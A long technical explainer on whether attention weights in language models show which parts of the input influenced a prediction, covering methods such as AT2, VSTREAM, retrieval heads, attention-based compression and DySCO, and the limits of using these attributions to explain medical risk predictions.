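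Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask, and warn that both methods would favour early tokens in models that have one. Attention sinks make this much worse. If every position in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token its average weight of 0.71 in every layer, each layer of the rollout would move 0.5 × 0.71 = 35.5% of the remaining score to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so it would keep all of that score. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together would have 0.645³² of the score, which is less than one millionth. Anyone using rollout on such a model has to remove the sink first.

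*Surrogate Fidelity* tested three ways of combining attention weights on newer models, using 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. It compared the attention that one open model gave to each sentence with how removing that sentence affected another open model's answer. The median r², the share of the variation that a straight line can explain, was 0.005 for average attention and 0.003 for both the maximum over heads and rollout.

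That is close to nothing. The use of two different models probably isn't the main reason, because average attention was very similar across the models, with a median r² of 0.90. The sign of the effects may explain more of it. Removing a sentence can push the answer towards "yes" or "no", so the effects can be positive or negative, while attention weights are never negative. The size of the change in one model's final vector is also never negative, and even when the researchers measured it by removing the sentence, it had a median r² of only 0.065 with the effects in another model. The result therefore shows that these recipes can't predict which way a sentence pushes the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they can't find the sentences that matter.

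### AT2

None of these recipes accounts for which heads matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2 ("Attribution with Attention"), which learns which heads matter from ablations. They got the idea partly from earlier work on specialized heads, such as retrieval heads, which tend to attend to the passage that answers the question.

Let a_h(s) be the attention that head h gives to a piece of the input s, which may be a word or a sentence. It is the sum of the weights on all tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the output that one wants to explain. Each head also has a coefficient θ_h, which is the same for all texts. The score of a piece is the weighted sum over all heads in all layers:

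score(s) = θ_1 a_1(s) + θ_2 a_2(s) + … + θ_n a_n(s)

If all the coefficients are equal, this is the same as averaging. An invented model with two heads shows what different coefficients can do:

| | Coefficient | Vaccinated | smoker | wheezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average attention | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| AT2 score | – | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.61 |

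The average puts "Vaccinated" level with "smoker", but AT2 ranks "Vaccinated" last because the head that attends to it has a low coefficient. Coefficients can also be negative, so a word can get a negative score, which is impossible with an average. Negative scores would identify words that count against the output only if some heads consistently attended to such words across texts.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

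1. They take 2,000 texts and let the model write a response to each.
2. For each text, they make 32 random ablations, each of which blocks every token of the context with a probability of one half.
3. They record the probability p that the model gives to a sentence of its original response after each ablation.
4. They predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
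5. Starting from equal coefficients, they adjust them to maximize the correlation between these predictions and log(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number without upper or lower limits.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then requires only the attention weights and the fixed coefficients, with no ablations.

### How AT2 performed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarized news articles and answered three sets of questions with accompanying documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For that model, the task was to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the final answer, on questions about short texts and about global political issues. They used 400 examples from each dataset.

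*Learning to Attribute with Attention* compared AT2 with average attention, gradients, and the *ContextCite* method, which fits a new linear model for each text using 32 to 256 ablations. The comparison used the top-k drop for the five highest-scoring pieces and the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and did about as well as ContextCite did with many ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

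Scoring a text with AT2 took less than half the time of one run of the model, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store. The *ContextCite* method needs at least 32 runs per text for similar results, so AT2 takes less total computation, including training, after about 2,000 texts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages and the other passages are distractors. They scored the passages, kept only the highest-scoring ones and let the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, the answers were better than with every passage included, and they improved more than with pruning by average attention or by *ContextCite* with 32 ablations. They had trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA, so it had an advantage over a general version.

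Pruning improved the answers, which suggests that the passages that influenced the model on this task were often relevant to the question. Faithfulness alone would not show this, because a passage can also influence a model by misleading it. Keeping such a passage would not improve the answer. None of the tests involved risk predictions, so it is unknown whether the same holds for patient records.

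### What the coefficients reveal

AT2 and average attention combine the same attention weights and differ only in their coefficients, which AT2 takes from ablations. AT2's success therefore shows that attention weights contain a good deal of information about influence, and its advantage over the average shows that the heads carrying that information have to be identified. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model, they were spread more evenly, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" would not work for every model.

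A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head passes on the decisive information. AT2 learns from correlations, so a head could get a large coefficient by attending to the right words while adding little to the output. This makes no difference for predicting influence, but someone who wants to know how the model works would have to remove the head and see how the output changes.

Even with better coefficients, the method would miss interactions between pieces, such as the redundancy between two mentions of "smoker" in the same record. It adds up the scores of separate pieces, so it captures only what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call first-order effects.

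Another limit is that attention helps the model assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, while AT2 explains the one the model chose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", and so probably attends to words relevant to either. Likewise, a model that assigns "high" a slightly higher probability than "low" may give much of its attention to evidence for "low".

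The coefficients are specific to one model, so a hospital that switches models has to train them again. The hospital also needs access to the model's attention weights, which companies that offer their models only over the internet don't usually provide.

### Extension to images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning models that take images as input. Such a model may write thousands of words about a diagram before it answers. The paper's method, VSTREAM, estimates which parts of the image influenced each step while the model is still writing.

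VSTREAM first uses a separate vision model to divide the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. For each reasoning step, it averages each head's attention to each region and combines these averages using learned coefficients. As with AT2, training used 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

Kang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths, science, documents, code and general questions about images. The table gives averages over all of them.

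| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Corrected gradients (LibraGrad) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 12 |
| VSTREAM | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| Removing regions | 0.72 | 1.02 | 150 |

VSTREAM came close to actual ablation with about one seventieth of the computation. Rollout did no better than average attention, which had an LDS of 0.40 or 0.41 in each of the four models. Random scores should have an LDS of about 0, but in the first row they have 0.30, which suggests that the table's figures are inflated and can't be compared with those of other studies. Comparisons within the table are still informative, and rollout and average attention were both much closer to random scores than to VSTREAM.

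A more flexible formula hardly helped. On one of the models, the linear version, with 1,152 coefficients, explained 65% of the variation in the effects of ablations, while a small neural network with about 295,000 parameters explained 67%. The averaged weights therefore probably don't contain most of the information that VSTREAM misses, or at least not in a form that a small network can use.

The coefficients depended more on the type of task than AT2's did. In the same model, coefficients learned only from maths problems had an LDS of 0.72 on maths but 0.54 on documents, while training on all five types of task raised the score on documents to 0.74. Coefficients learned without medical images still had an LDS of 0.67 on questions about radiology scans, compared with 0.41 for average attention. This score measures how well they predicted which regions of a scan affected the model's answer,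 whether or not those regions showed signs of disease.

Kang and colleagues also found that the estimated influence tended to shift more from region to region when a model was heading for a wrong answer. After 30% of the reasoning, a measure of this shifting distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.69, which is better than chance but too low to rely on as a warning sign.

However, VSTREAM was trained only on examples the model had answered correctly. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the match between estimated and actual effects got worse after about a fifth of the text. The estimates are therefore least reliable for wrong answers, which are the ones a doctor would most need explained.

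## Finding relevant passages in long documents

The strongest evidence that attention can track relevance comes from tasks in which a model has to find one or two sentences among tens of thousands of words. A small share of attention heads do this well enough to work as a search engine. Developers have also used attention weights to discard most of a text, and the model's answers stayed about as accurate.

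### Retrieval heads

Much of this work starts from the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. Repeating the test with longer texts and different hiding places shows where the model fails.

Wu and colleagues used the test to look for heads that copy the needle into the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, describe the procedure. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is

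retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "allergic to penicillin", counted as three tokens. A head's highest weight is on the matching word in the record when the model writes "allergic" and "penicillin", but on the first token of the record when the model writes "to", so the head's score is 2/3. Researchers average the score over many needles and call a head a retrieval head if its average is above some threshold.

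Few heads qualify as retrieval heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) set the threshold at 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 40 of its 1,024 heads passed. The average score across the model was 0.017. For Qwen3-8B they lowered the threshold to 0.05, and 79 of 1,152 heads passed. These thresholds are lenient, since even at 0.1 a head that copies one needle token in ten can qualify.

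To test whether such heads matter for the answer, researchers switch them off. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a "magic word" in the text, a random string of characters that the model could not know from its training. For each token of the answer, they ran Llama 3.1 8B once to see which heads were copying, switched those heads off and ran the model again. The model then failed at nearly every text length and hiding place. It failed only in some of the tests when they instead switched off the same average number of heads, chosen either at random or for having the highest average retrieval scores.

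This comparison favours the heads that Lin and colleagues chose token by token, because they selected heads that were already attending to the right token. Even so, it shows that these heads help carry the needle into the answer and don't just happen to attend to it.

Ma and Okazaki had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off, and trained it to prefer the normal answers. This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on HELMET, a collection of tasks with long texts, from 46.4 to 48.7 at a length of 128,000 tokens. The same training with randomly chosen heads switched off raised it only to 47.0. The difference was largest for ranking passages by relevance, where the score rose from 13.7 to 18.2 after the training that used retrieval heads but fell to 10.8 after the training that used random ones.

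In Qwen3-8B the gain was only 0.9 points, and switching off random heads worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki suggest that retrieval is spread over more heads in this model, so the remaining heads make up for those switched off. If so, switching off a few heads can understate their role, just as deleting one of two mentions of "smoker" can understate the word's influence.

### Heads chosen by the question

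The retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying, so it is a poor guide for risk predictions. For example, a model that writes "high" after a note about smoking and wheezing copies no words from the note.

Zhang and colleagues therefore choose heads by how much attention the question gives to the evidence. For a head and a passage, they calculate

score = average over the question's tokens of the total weight on the passage

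An attention head's score for a passage is the total weight it gives the passage from each question token, averaged over those tokens. If a question has two tokens, and the head gives the passage a total weight of 0.3 from one and 0.5 from the other, the score is 0.4. The method averages these scores over example questions for which people have marked the relevant passage, and keeps the heads with the highest averages. The examples don't need correct answers, and 70 of them were enough.

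In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 retrieval heads. Switching off the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the retrieval heads did much less damage, although researchers had used that same test to select them.

To search a document, Zhang and colleagues add up the attention that 16 query-focused heads give to each passage. They then replace the question with "N/A" and subtract the attention each passage still receives. This removes attention unrelated to the question, such as attention a passage gets because of its position.

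The table compares different choices of heads on two tasks. In re-ranking, the model sorts passages by relevance, and the score (out of 100) is higher when the relevant passages are nearer the top. In the other task, the model searches a long chat history for relevant messages, and the score is the percentage of relevant messages among its top results.

| Heads used | Re-ranking, Llama 3.1 8B | Chat history, Llama 3.1 8B | Re-ranking, Qwen2.5 7B | Chat history, Qwen2.5 7B |
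|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 retrieval heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Averaging all heads worked better than using 16 random ones, so even the crude average contains some information about which passages answer a question. But in Llama, 16 well-chosen heads did considerably better than all 1,024. The choice of heads was also stable: when Zhang and colleagues selected heads using three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared at least 50 heads.

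Most of the improvement in re-ranking came from the new formula rather than from more realistic examples. The Llama heads selected by applying the formula to the needle test scored 46.8, close to the 47.5 in the table.

In the standard version of the re-ranking task, a keyword search first selects 200 passages. Re-ranking them with query-focused heads in Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7, compared with 38.4 for the keyword search alone and 46.3 for having the model write out the ranking. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, writing out the ranking scored higher than using the heads (51.9 against 50.1) but required more than 200 calls to the model.

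Better search also improved answers. Llama 3.1 8B performed more than 10% better on questions about chat histories and claims about whole books when given only the highest-scoring passages than when given the full text. Pruning passages with AT2 had a similar benefit on shorter texts.

However, a model that finds the relevant evidence may still use it poorly. On the claims about books, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters in its top five, almost as many as the 70-billion-parameter model (98.2%). When the models then judged the claims using those chapters, the small one scored 24% and the large one 74%.

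### Differences between layers and between tokens

Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, measured how well each layer of three small models finds the right paragraph for questions that take several steps. For example, to find the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, a model first has to find out that the fire was in 1871. In each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and scored each paragraph by its most heavily weighted token.

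In Llama 3.2 3B, only certain layers, mostly in the second half of the network, ranked the right paragraphs near the top. Earlier layers were better at finding the paragraph for the first step, and later layers were better at finding paragraphs for the steps that build on it.

A heat map of a single layer can miss part of the evidence, even if that layer is good at finding relevant passages. Fu and colleagues point out that background information is unlikely to get much attention in the layers that are best at this, because earlier layers have already added it to the vectors at other positions. In the Chicago example, a late layer might highlight the population figure but not the date of the fire.

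Their search tool fills this gap by combining attention from the best layers with a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences. It also retrieves paragraphs that mention the same people, places or things. With Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged an F1 score of 0.55 on six collections of single documents, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. On 35 documents averaging 106,000 words, it scored 0.47 against 0.42, but only 0.32 when Qwen2.5 3B supplied the attention weights. These figures are good evidence for the combination, but they don't show how much attention contributes.

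The heads that copy from the needle also change from one token of the answer to the next. Lin and colleagues found that an average of 13 heads in Llama 3.1 8B copied from the needle at each token, but 238 different heads did so at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens were active at both. When the researchers switched off some of the active heads, others began to copy, including several with high average retrieval scores. Accuracy still fell, and reached zero once 20 heads were off.

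They also tested whether choosing heads anew for each token helps. On HotpotQA's two-passage questions, they predicted the five most useful heads from the model's internal state and let the model attend only to text around the tokens with the highest weights in those heads. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Heads chosen per token | Fixed retrieval heads | Fixed random heads | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
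| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.305 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.111 | 0.233 |

Choosing heads separately for each token clearly helped in one model, hurt in another and made little difference in the rest. A fixed set of heads therefore seems good enough for finding passages in general. Using it to explain one token, such as the "high" in a risk prediction, is riskier because the set may leave out some of the heads that mattered for that token.

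### Discarding text with little attention

If attention finds the relevant text, a model should be able to do without the rest. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, tested this on questions for which a search engine had supplied 100 short Wikipedia extracts each. Their method works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B processes an instruction, the extracts and the question through its first 13 layers.
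2. Selected heads from the next layer supply the attention weights from the question to the instruction and to each extract.
3. The method keeps the extracts with the highest weights until they and the instruction together account for 95% of the attention. It stops earlier if the next extract has less than 1%.
4. The complete model answers the question using only the extracts that remain.

In one version, Luo and colleagues used the weights as they were. In another, they first trained the last of these layers to give more attention to relevant extracts. The table shows averages over five sets of questions.

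| Text given to the model | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3% |
| All 100 extracts | 1× | 42.3% |
| The search engine's top five | 18.3× | 39.6% |
| Chosen by original attention weights | 17.0× | 42.3% |
| Chosen by trained attention weights | 17.0× | 44.2% |

The original weights discarded about 94% of the text without lowering average accuracy, and they chose better than the search engine did at a similar length. (A separate comparison of layers gives different figures for the untrained version, 44.2% accuracy at 6.2× compression.)

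Without training, accuracy depended heavily on which layer the weights came from. With weights taken after 7 layers, it was 12.4%, worse than with no extracts. After 23 or 31 layers, it was about 26%, because the method discarded almost everything. Training raised all three versions to between 41% and 44%, so the layers contained usable information that could not be found from their original weights.

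Luo and colleagues also found that the untrained weights could be high on irrelevant extracts, especially when none of the 100 was relevant. Because the weights add up to 1, a heat map of a healthy patient's record will also highlight something even if the record contains no risk factors. Luo and colleagues trained the model to put its attention on the instruction when no extract was relevant. The less attention the instruction received, the better the answers tended to be, but the correlation for individual questions was only 0.35.

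Other methods discard text while the model is working. A model normally stores the key and value vectors of every token it has processed, which takes a lot of memory in a long conversation. According to Lai and colleagues, methods such as H2O and SnapKV delete stored tokens based on the attention they have received so far. A detail nobody has asked about yet may have received little attention, and if the method deletes it, the model can't return to it.

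Models with sparse attention keep everything in memory but attend to only part of it at a time. In the MiniMax design, a small additional component selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each position. Lai and colleagues trained this component to imitate the model's own attention weights. It scores every token, ranks blocks by their highest-scoring token, and always includes the block around the current position.

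They compared this design with ordinary attention in models of 109 billion parameters. At a length of 128,000 tokens, a model converted to sparse attention scored 72.1 on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, and the ordinary model scored 72.0. On HELMET, the scores were 45.9 and 46.5. The largest loss, from 34.6 to 32.5, was in re-ranking and questions about retrieved documents. These losses are small given that each position selected only about 1.6% of the text.

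Preserved accuracy proves that the remaining text was sufficient for the tasks in the test, but not that the weights rank that text correctly. Suppose a method keeps five sentences of a patient's record, and the prediction depends entirely on the one with the lowest weight. The prediction would be just as accurate if the method had ranked that sentence first, so the test can't detect the error. The discarded sentences may also be relevant, for example if they repeat a fact from the remaining ones.

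With sparse attention, the blocks selected at the last position may omit text that the prediction depends on. Every position selects its own blocks, separately in each layer and for each of four groups of heads, so a sentence outside the last position's blocks can still affect the prediction through an earlier position.

### Position in the document

Attention also depends on position in the text. In 2023, Nelson Liu and others described a problem they called "lost in the middle", in which language models were worse at retrieving information from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end.

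*Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) found a matching pattern in attention weights when models make predictions from tables. The researchers generated artificial data in which ten variables determine an outcome. The prompt contained 10 or 20 complete rows, and the model had to predict the outcome for a new one. The order of the rows should not affect the prediction.

In Llama 3 8B, attention averaged over the heads was higher for the first and last rows than for those in between, forming a U-shaped curve. Within each row, it was also highest for the first and last variables. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the variables, the extra attention stayed with those positions, whichever variables were now in them. In a table of patients' data, the first column could therefore get a high weight just because it comes first.

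The predictions also depended on row order. Reversing the rows changed the average error of Llama 3 8B by 9.7% with 10 rows and by 3.7% with 20. For GPT-4o-mini with 10 rows of the same kind of data, reversing them raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the rows were in no particular order reduced the error only to 1.26.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the uneven attention partly explains why predictions depend on order. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the weights or removing single rows. Attention also cannot explain everything they found. Renaming the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed GPT-4o-mini's error by up to 82%, even though every variable stayed in the same position.

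Newer models have less trouble with the middle of a text. Fu and colleagues hid needles in documents of about 100,000 tokens and counted the attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B whose highest weight was on the needle. The number did not drop when the needle was in the middle. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the problem as less pronounced in modern models, citing Qwen3-8B's strong results on RULER.

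However, models can still do worse on longer inputs even when the position of the relevant text makes little difference. Ye and colleagues gave models a list of connections between points and asked for the path from one point to another. Each point on the path had only one way out, so the model just had to look up the next connection several times. Qwen3-8B found the correct path in 57% of cases with a list of 4,000 tokens, but in only 19% with 16,000 and 1% with 32,000. Qwen3-32B fell from 80% to 21%. Both are far weaker than the best current models, which may handle much longer lists.

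### Raising the attention on relevant text

Ye and colleagues looked at the query-focused heads during these failures. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, but the attention it received dropped sharply.

The softmax can produce this combination. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and all others have a score of 0. With n tokens in total, its weight is

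weight = e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

This gives the relevant token an attention weight of 0.43 with 4,000 tokens and 0.09 with 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, it still receives far more attention than any other single token, but the irrelevant tokens together receive 91%.

DySCO, Ye and colleagues' method, is meant to reverse this dilution. Before the model writes a token, DySCO runs the model up to its middle layers to collect the attention of the query-focused heads. It selects the tokens that together account for at least 95% of this attention, up to a maximum of 8,192. It then runs the whole model, adding a constant, log β, to the selected tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies the exponentials of those scores by β. In the example with 32,000 tokens, a β of 4 would raise the relevant token's weight from 0.09 to 0.27 if the method selected only that token.

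The table shows how often the models found the correct path. "Uniform sharpening" increases the differences between all scores without selecting any tokens.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 45% | 19% | 1% |
| with uniform sharpening | 59% | 46% | 25% | 2% |
| with DySCO | 65% | 51% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 67% | 32% | 21% |
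| with uniform sharpening | 82% | 68% | 40% | 19% |
| with DySCO | 79% | 71% | 46% | 33% |

DySCO also helped on more realistic tasks. At a length of 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on the claims about books. It also raised the score by 3.5 points on a test of finding the right passage among very similar conversations, but Ye and colleagues had used that test to choose the method's settings.

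These results are evidence that attention to the right text affects the answer. Performance hardly improved in the study that raised attention to function words. DySCO probably worked better because it selects tokens that matter for the current step.

Ye and colleagues checked this by replacing parts of their method in Qwen3-8B. In one variant, random heads selected the tokens. In another, the query-focused heads selected them only once, at the start, using a criterion similar to SnapKV's.

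| Method | LongBench v2 (64,000 tokens) | Finding paths (16,000 tokens) | Multiple-choice questions (128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Tokens selected once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

Randomly chosen heads gave almost half of the gain on LongBench v2, so part of the benefit there doesn't depend on finding the best heads. On the path task, they gave almost none. Selecting the tokens only once worked less well, especially for paths, where the relevant connection changes at every step. This supports the worry about methods that permanently delete tokens that receive little attention.

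### A risk factor mentioned once

A decisive fact that appears only once, in the middle of a long record, is a harder case for attention. Suppose a doctor asks the model whether a patient's risk of sepsis is high, and the patient's 30,000-token record contains the line "Splenectomy 1998 after car accident" about halfway through. The line matters because people without a spleen are more likely to get severe bacterial infections. None of the studies above tested such a case, but they give some idea of what could go wrong.

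This line is harder to find than a typical needle. The question "What is the magic word?" shares most of its words with the sentence that answers it, but connecting "sepsis" with "splenectomy" requires knowing what the spleen does. The model also can't copy its answer from the record. The line's position in the middle is probably not the main difficulty, at least for models like those Fu and colleagues tested.

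Query-focused heads are better suited than retrieval heads to finding relevant passages, because a head doesn't have to copy text to be selected as query-focused. In the re-ranking tests with Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 76.7 on questions about Covid-19 research, compared with 59.5 for keyword search. But on another set of medical questions they scored only 35.3, compared with 32.2 for keyword search, so they may miss some medical connections.

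Even if these heads rank the line first, it may be hard to see in a heat map because it is only a few tokens long, and averaging over all heads would dilute its weight further. Ranking the sentences by the attention of query-focused heads is a better way to find it than looking for the darkest colour.

Compression is more dangerous because it can delete a fact that the record mentions only once. Average accuracy would hardly reveal the loss. If 10 of 1,000 patients have such a decisive fact and a method deletes it every time, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, which a gain on other patients could easily hide. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the trained version of AttnComp improved average accuracy by 1.9 points even though it lost 0.9 points on one of the five question sets.

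A hospital could test its own model by inserting the line at different depths in the records of patients who still have their spleens. At each depth, it would record how the line ranks by attention and how much deleting it changes the predicted risk. Because the line occurs only once, deleting it removes the fact completely, unless other parts of the record hint at it.

If the prediction changes but the line ranks low, the model used something that the attention weights don't reflect. In the path task, query-focused heads usually ranked the right connection near the top even when the model got most of the steps wrong, so a model may also rank the splenectomy high and still predict a low risk.

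## When a word the model used is a risk factor and when it is not

Even if a hospital's attribution method were perfectly faithful, so that every highlighted word drove the model's prediction, the highlights would only be facts about the model. A model can use a word for a bad reason, or for a good reason unrelated to what makes people ill.

### Predictors and causes

A model may use a feature that doesn't predict the outcome. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found cases where the statement "no recent travel" made a model favor an asthma attack more strongly as the diagnosis. A lack of recent travel is not a sign of asthma, so a faithful attribution would highlight a phrase that shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

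A predictor is associated with the outcome in real patients, whether or not it helps cause it. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is an example. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk of coronary heart disease is 1.33 times as high for each standard deviation of measured C-reactive protein. But when genes raise the level, the risk ratio is 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13), which suggests that the protein doesn't cause the disease.

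A causal risk factor helps bring about the outcome. LDL cholesterol qualifies because studies that follow patients over time, genetic studies and randomised trials all support a causal role, and lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes.

Petroaie and colleagues call any predictor a "risk marker" and reserve "risk factor" for causes. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, point out that researchers use "risk factor" for both predictors and causes. They would rather drop the term, and they blame the confusion for some expensive mistakes. HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease so well that companies developed a class of drugs to raise it. The drugs failed, and HDL now looks like a predictor but not a cause.

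A predictor that isn't a cause can still be useful. C-reactive protein helps identify people who would benefit from statins, and a clinic that only wants to know which patients to phone first doesn't need to know the causes. Conversely, a cause may not predict anything. If everyone in a town breathes the same polluted air, pollution can't help a model distinguish the people who will fall ill from the rest, so no attribution will highlight it.

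### Did the word raise or lower the risk?

As with "Vaccinated" in the three-word note, a high attention weight doesn't show whether a word pushed the predicted risk up or down, because the weights are never negative. In an invented record containing the phrase "no history of diabetes", the model predicts a 20% risk of kidney disease and gives "diabetes" the highest attention weight, although the patient doesn't have diabetes.

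Ablation can reveal the direction, but the result depends on what one removes:

| Text in the record | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| "no history of diabetes" | 20% |
| the whole phrase deleted | 26% |
| "history of diabetes" ("no" deleted) | 45% |

Deleting the whole phrase raises the predicted risk by 6 points, because the record no longer shows whether the patient has diabetes. Deleting only "no" raises it by 25 points, because the record now shows that the patient has it. Liao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that removing "no chest pain" from a case is not the same as stating that the patient has chest pain.

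Word order also matters because of the causal mask. The vector at "diabetes" may already represent an absent disease in "no history of diabetes", but not in "Diabetes: none", where the negation comes later.

Liao and colleagues also found the clearest errors in how models used negation. They split each case into separate statements, showed the models different subsets, and recorded how strongly each model preferred a diagnosis to its closest rival. Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 of the strongest effects in one dataset. They accepted 111, questioned 8 and rejected 11. All the rejected effects involved negated or absent findings. The sample deliberately included suspicious cases, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate. Across the whole dataset, apparent misuse of negated findings made up only 1.2% to 3.0% of the total strength of the effects, depending on the model.

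### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often an attribution gets the direction wrong. Their test takes the item with the largest score (ignoring any minus sign), removes it and calculates

change = confidence in the predicted class − confidence without the top item

An attribution violates faithfulness if the score and the change have different signs. For raw attention, this means the model became more confident after its most heavily weighted word was removed.

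They applied the test to nine attribution methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing an item. The table shows the share of violations for attention and for three scores that combine attention with a gradient. The gradient here measures how the prediction would change if the attention weight rose slightly.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
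|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

For roughly a third of the inputs, the word with the most attention counted against the model's answer. Norm-weighted attention did about as badly. Other faithfulness measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, hardly differed between inputs with and without this error, because they cover many words and the error often affects only the top-ranked word.

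Liu and colleagues mainly blame the missing minus sign, but judging from their figures, it seems to be only part of the problem. The scores in the last row also have no minus sign, yet they produced fewer violations than the scores that used only the gradient's sign. The size of the gradient probably helps to choose a better top word.

The text models in the experiment were small networks with a single attention step, and the transformers only answered questions about images, so the percentages may not apply to current language models. Passing the test also doesn't show whether a phrase raised or lowered the predicted risk. If a model predicts "low risk" because of "no history of diabetes", deleting the phrase lowers its confidence in "low", so a high attention weight on the phrase passes, but a doctor could still mistake the phrase for a risk factor. A useful score needs a sign that shows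 whether the phrase raised or lowered the predicted risk, whichever class the model predicted.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Even when a model gets the direction of an association right and the attribution shows it correctly, the conclusion about patients can be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

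One of the systems learned readable rules from the data, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project, reports that doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, these patients usually went straight to hospital and often into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's (2017) slides add that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

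The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use them on patients because, although it could have corrected the asthma problem, it had no way to find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see and change its coefficient for asthma.

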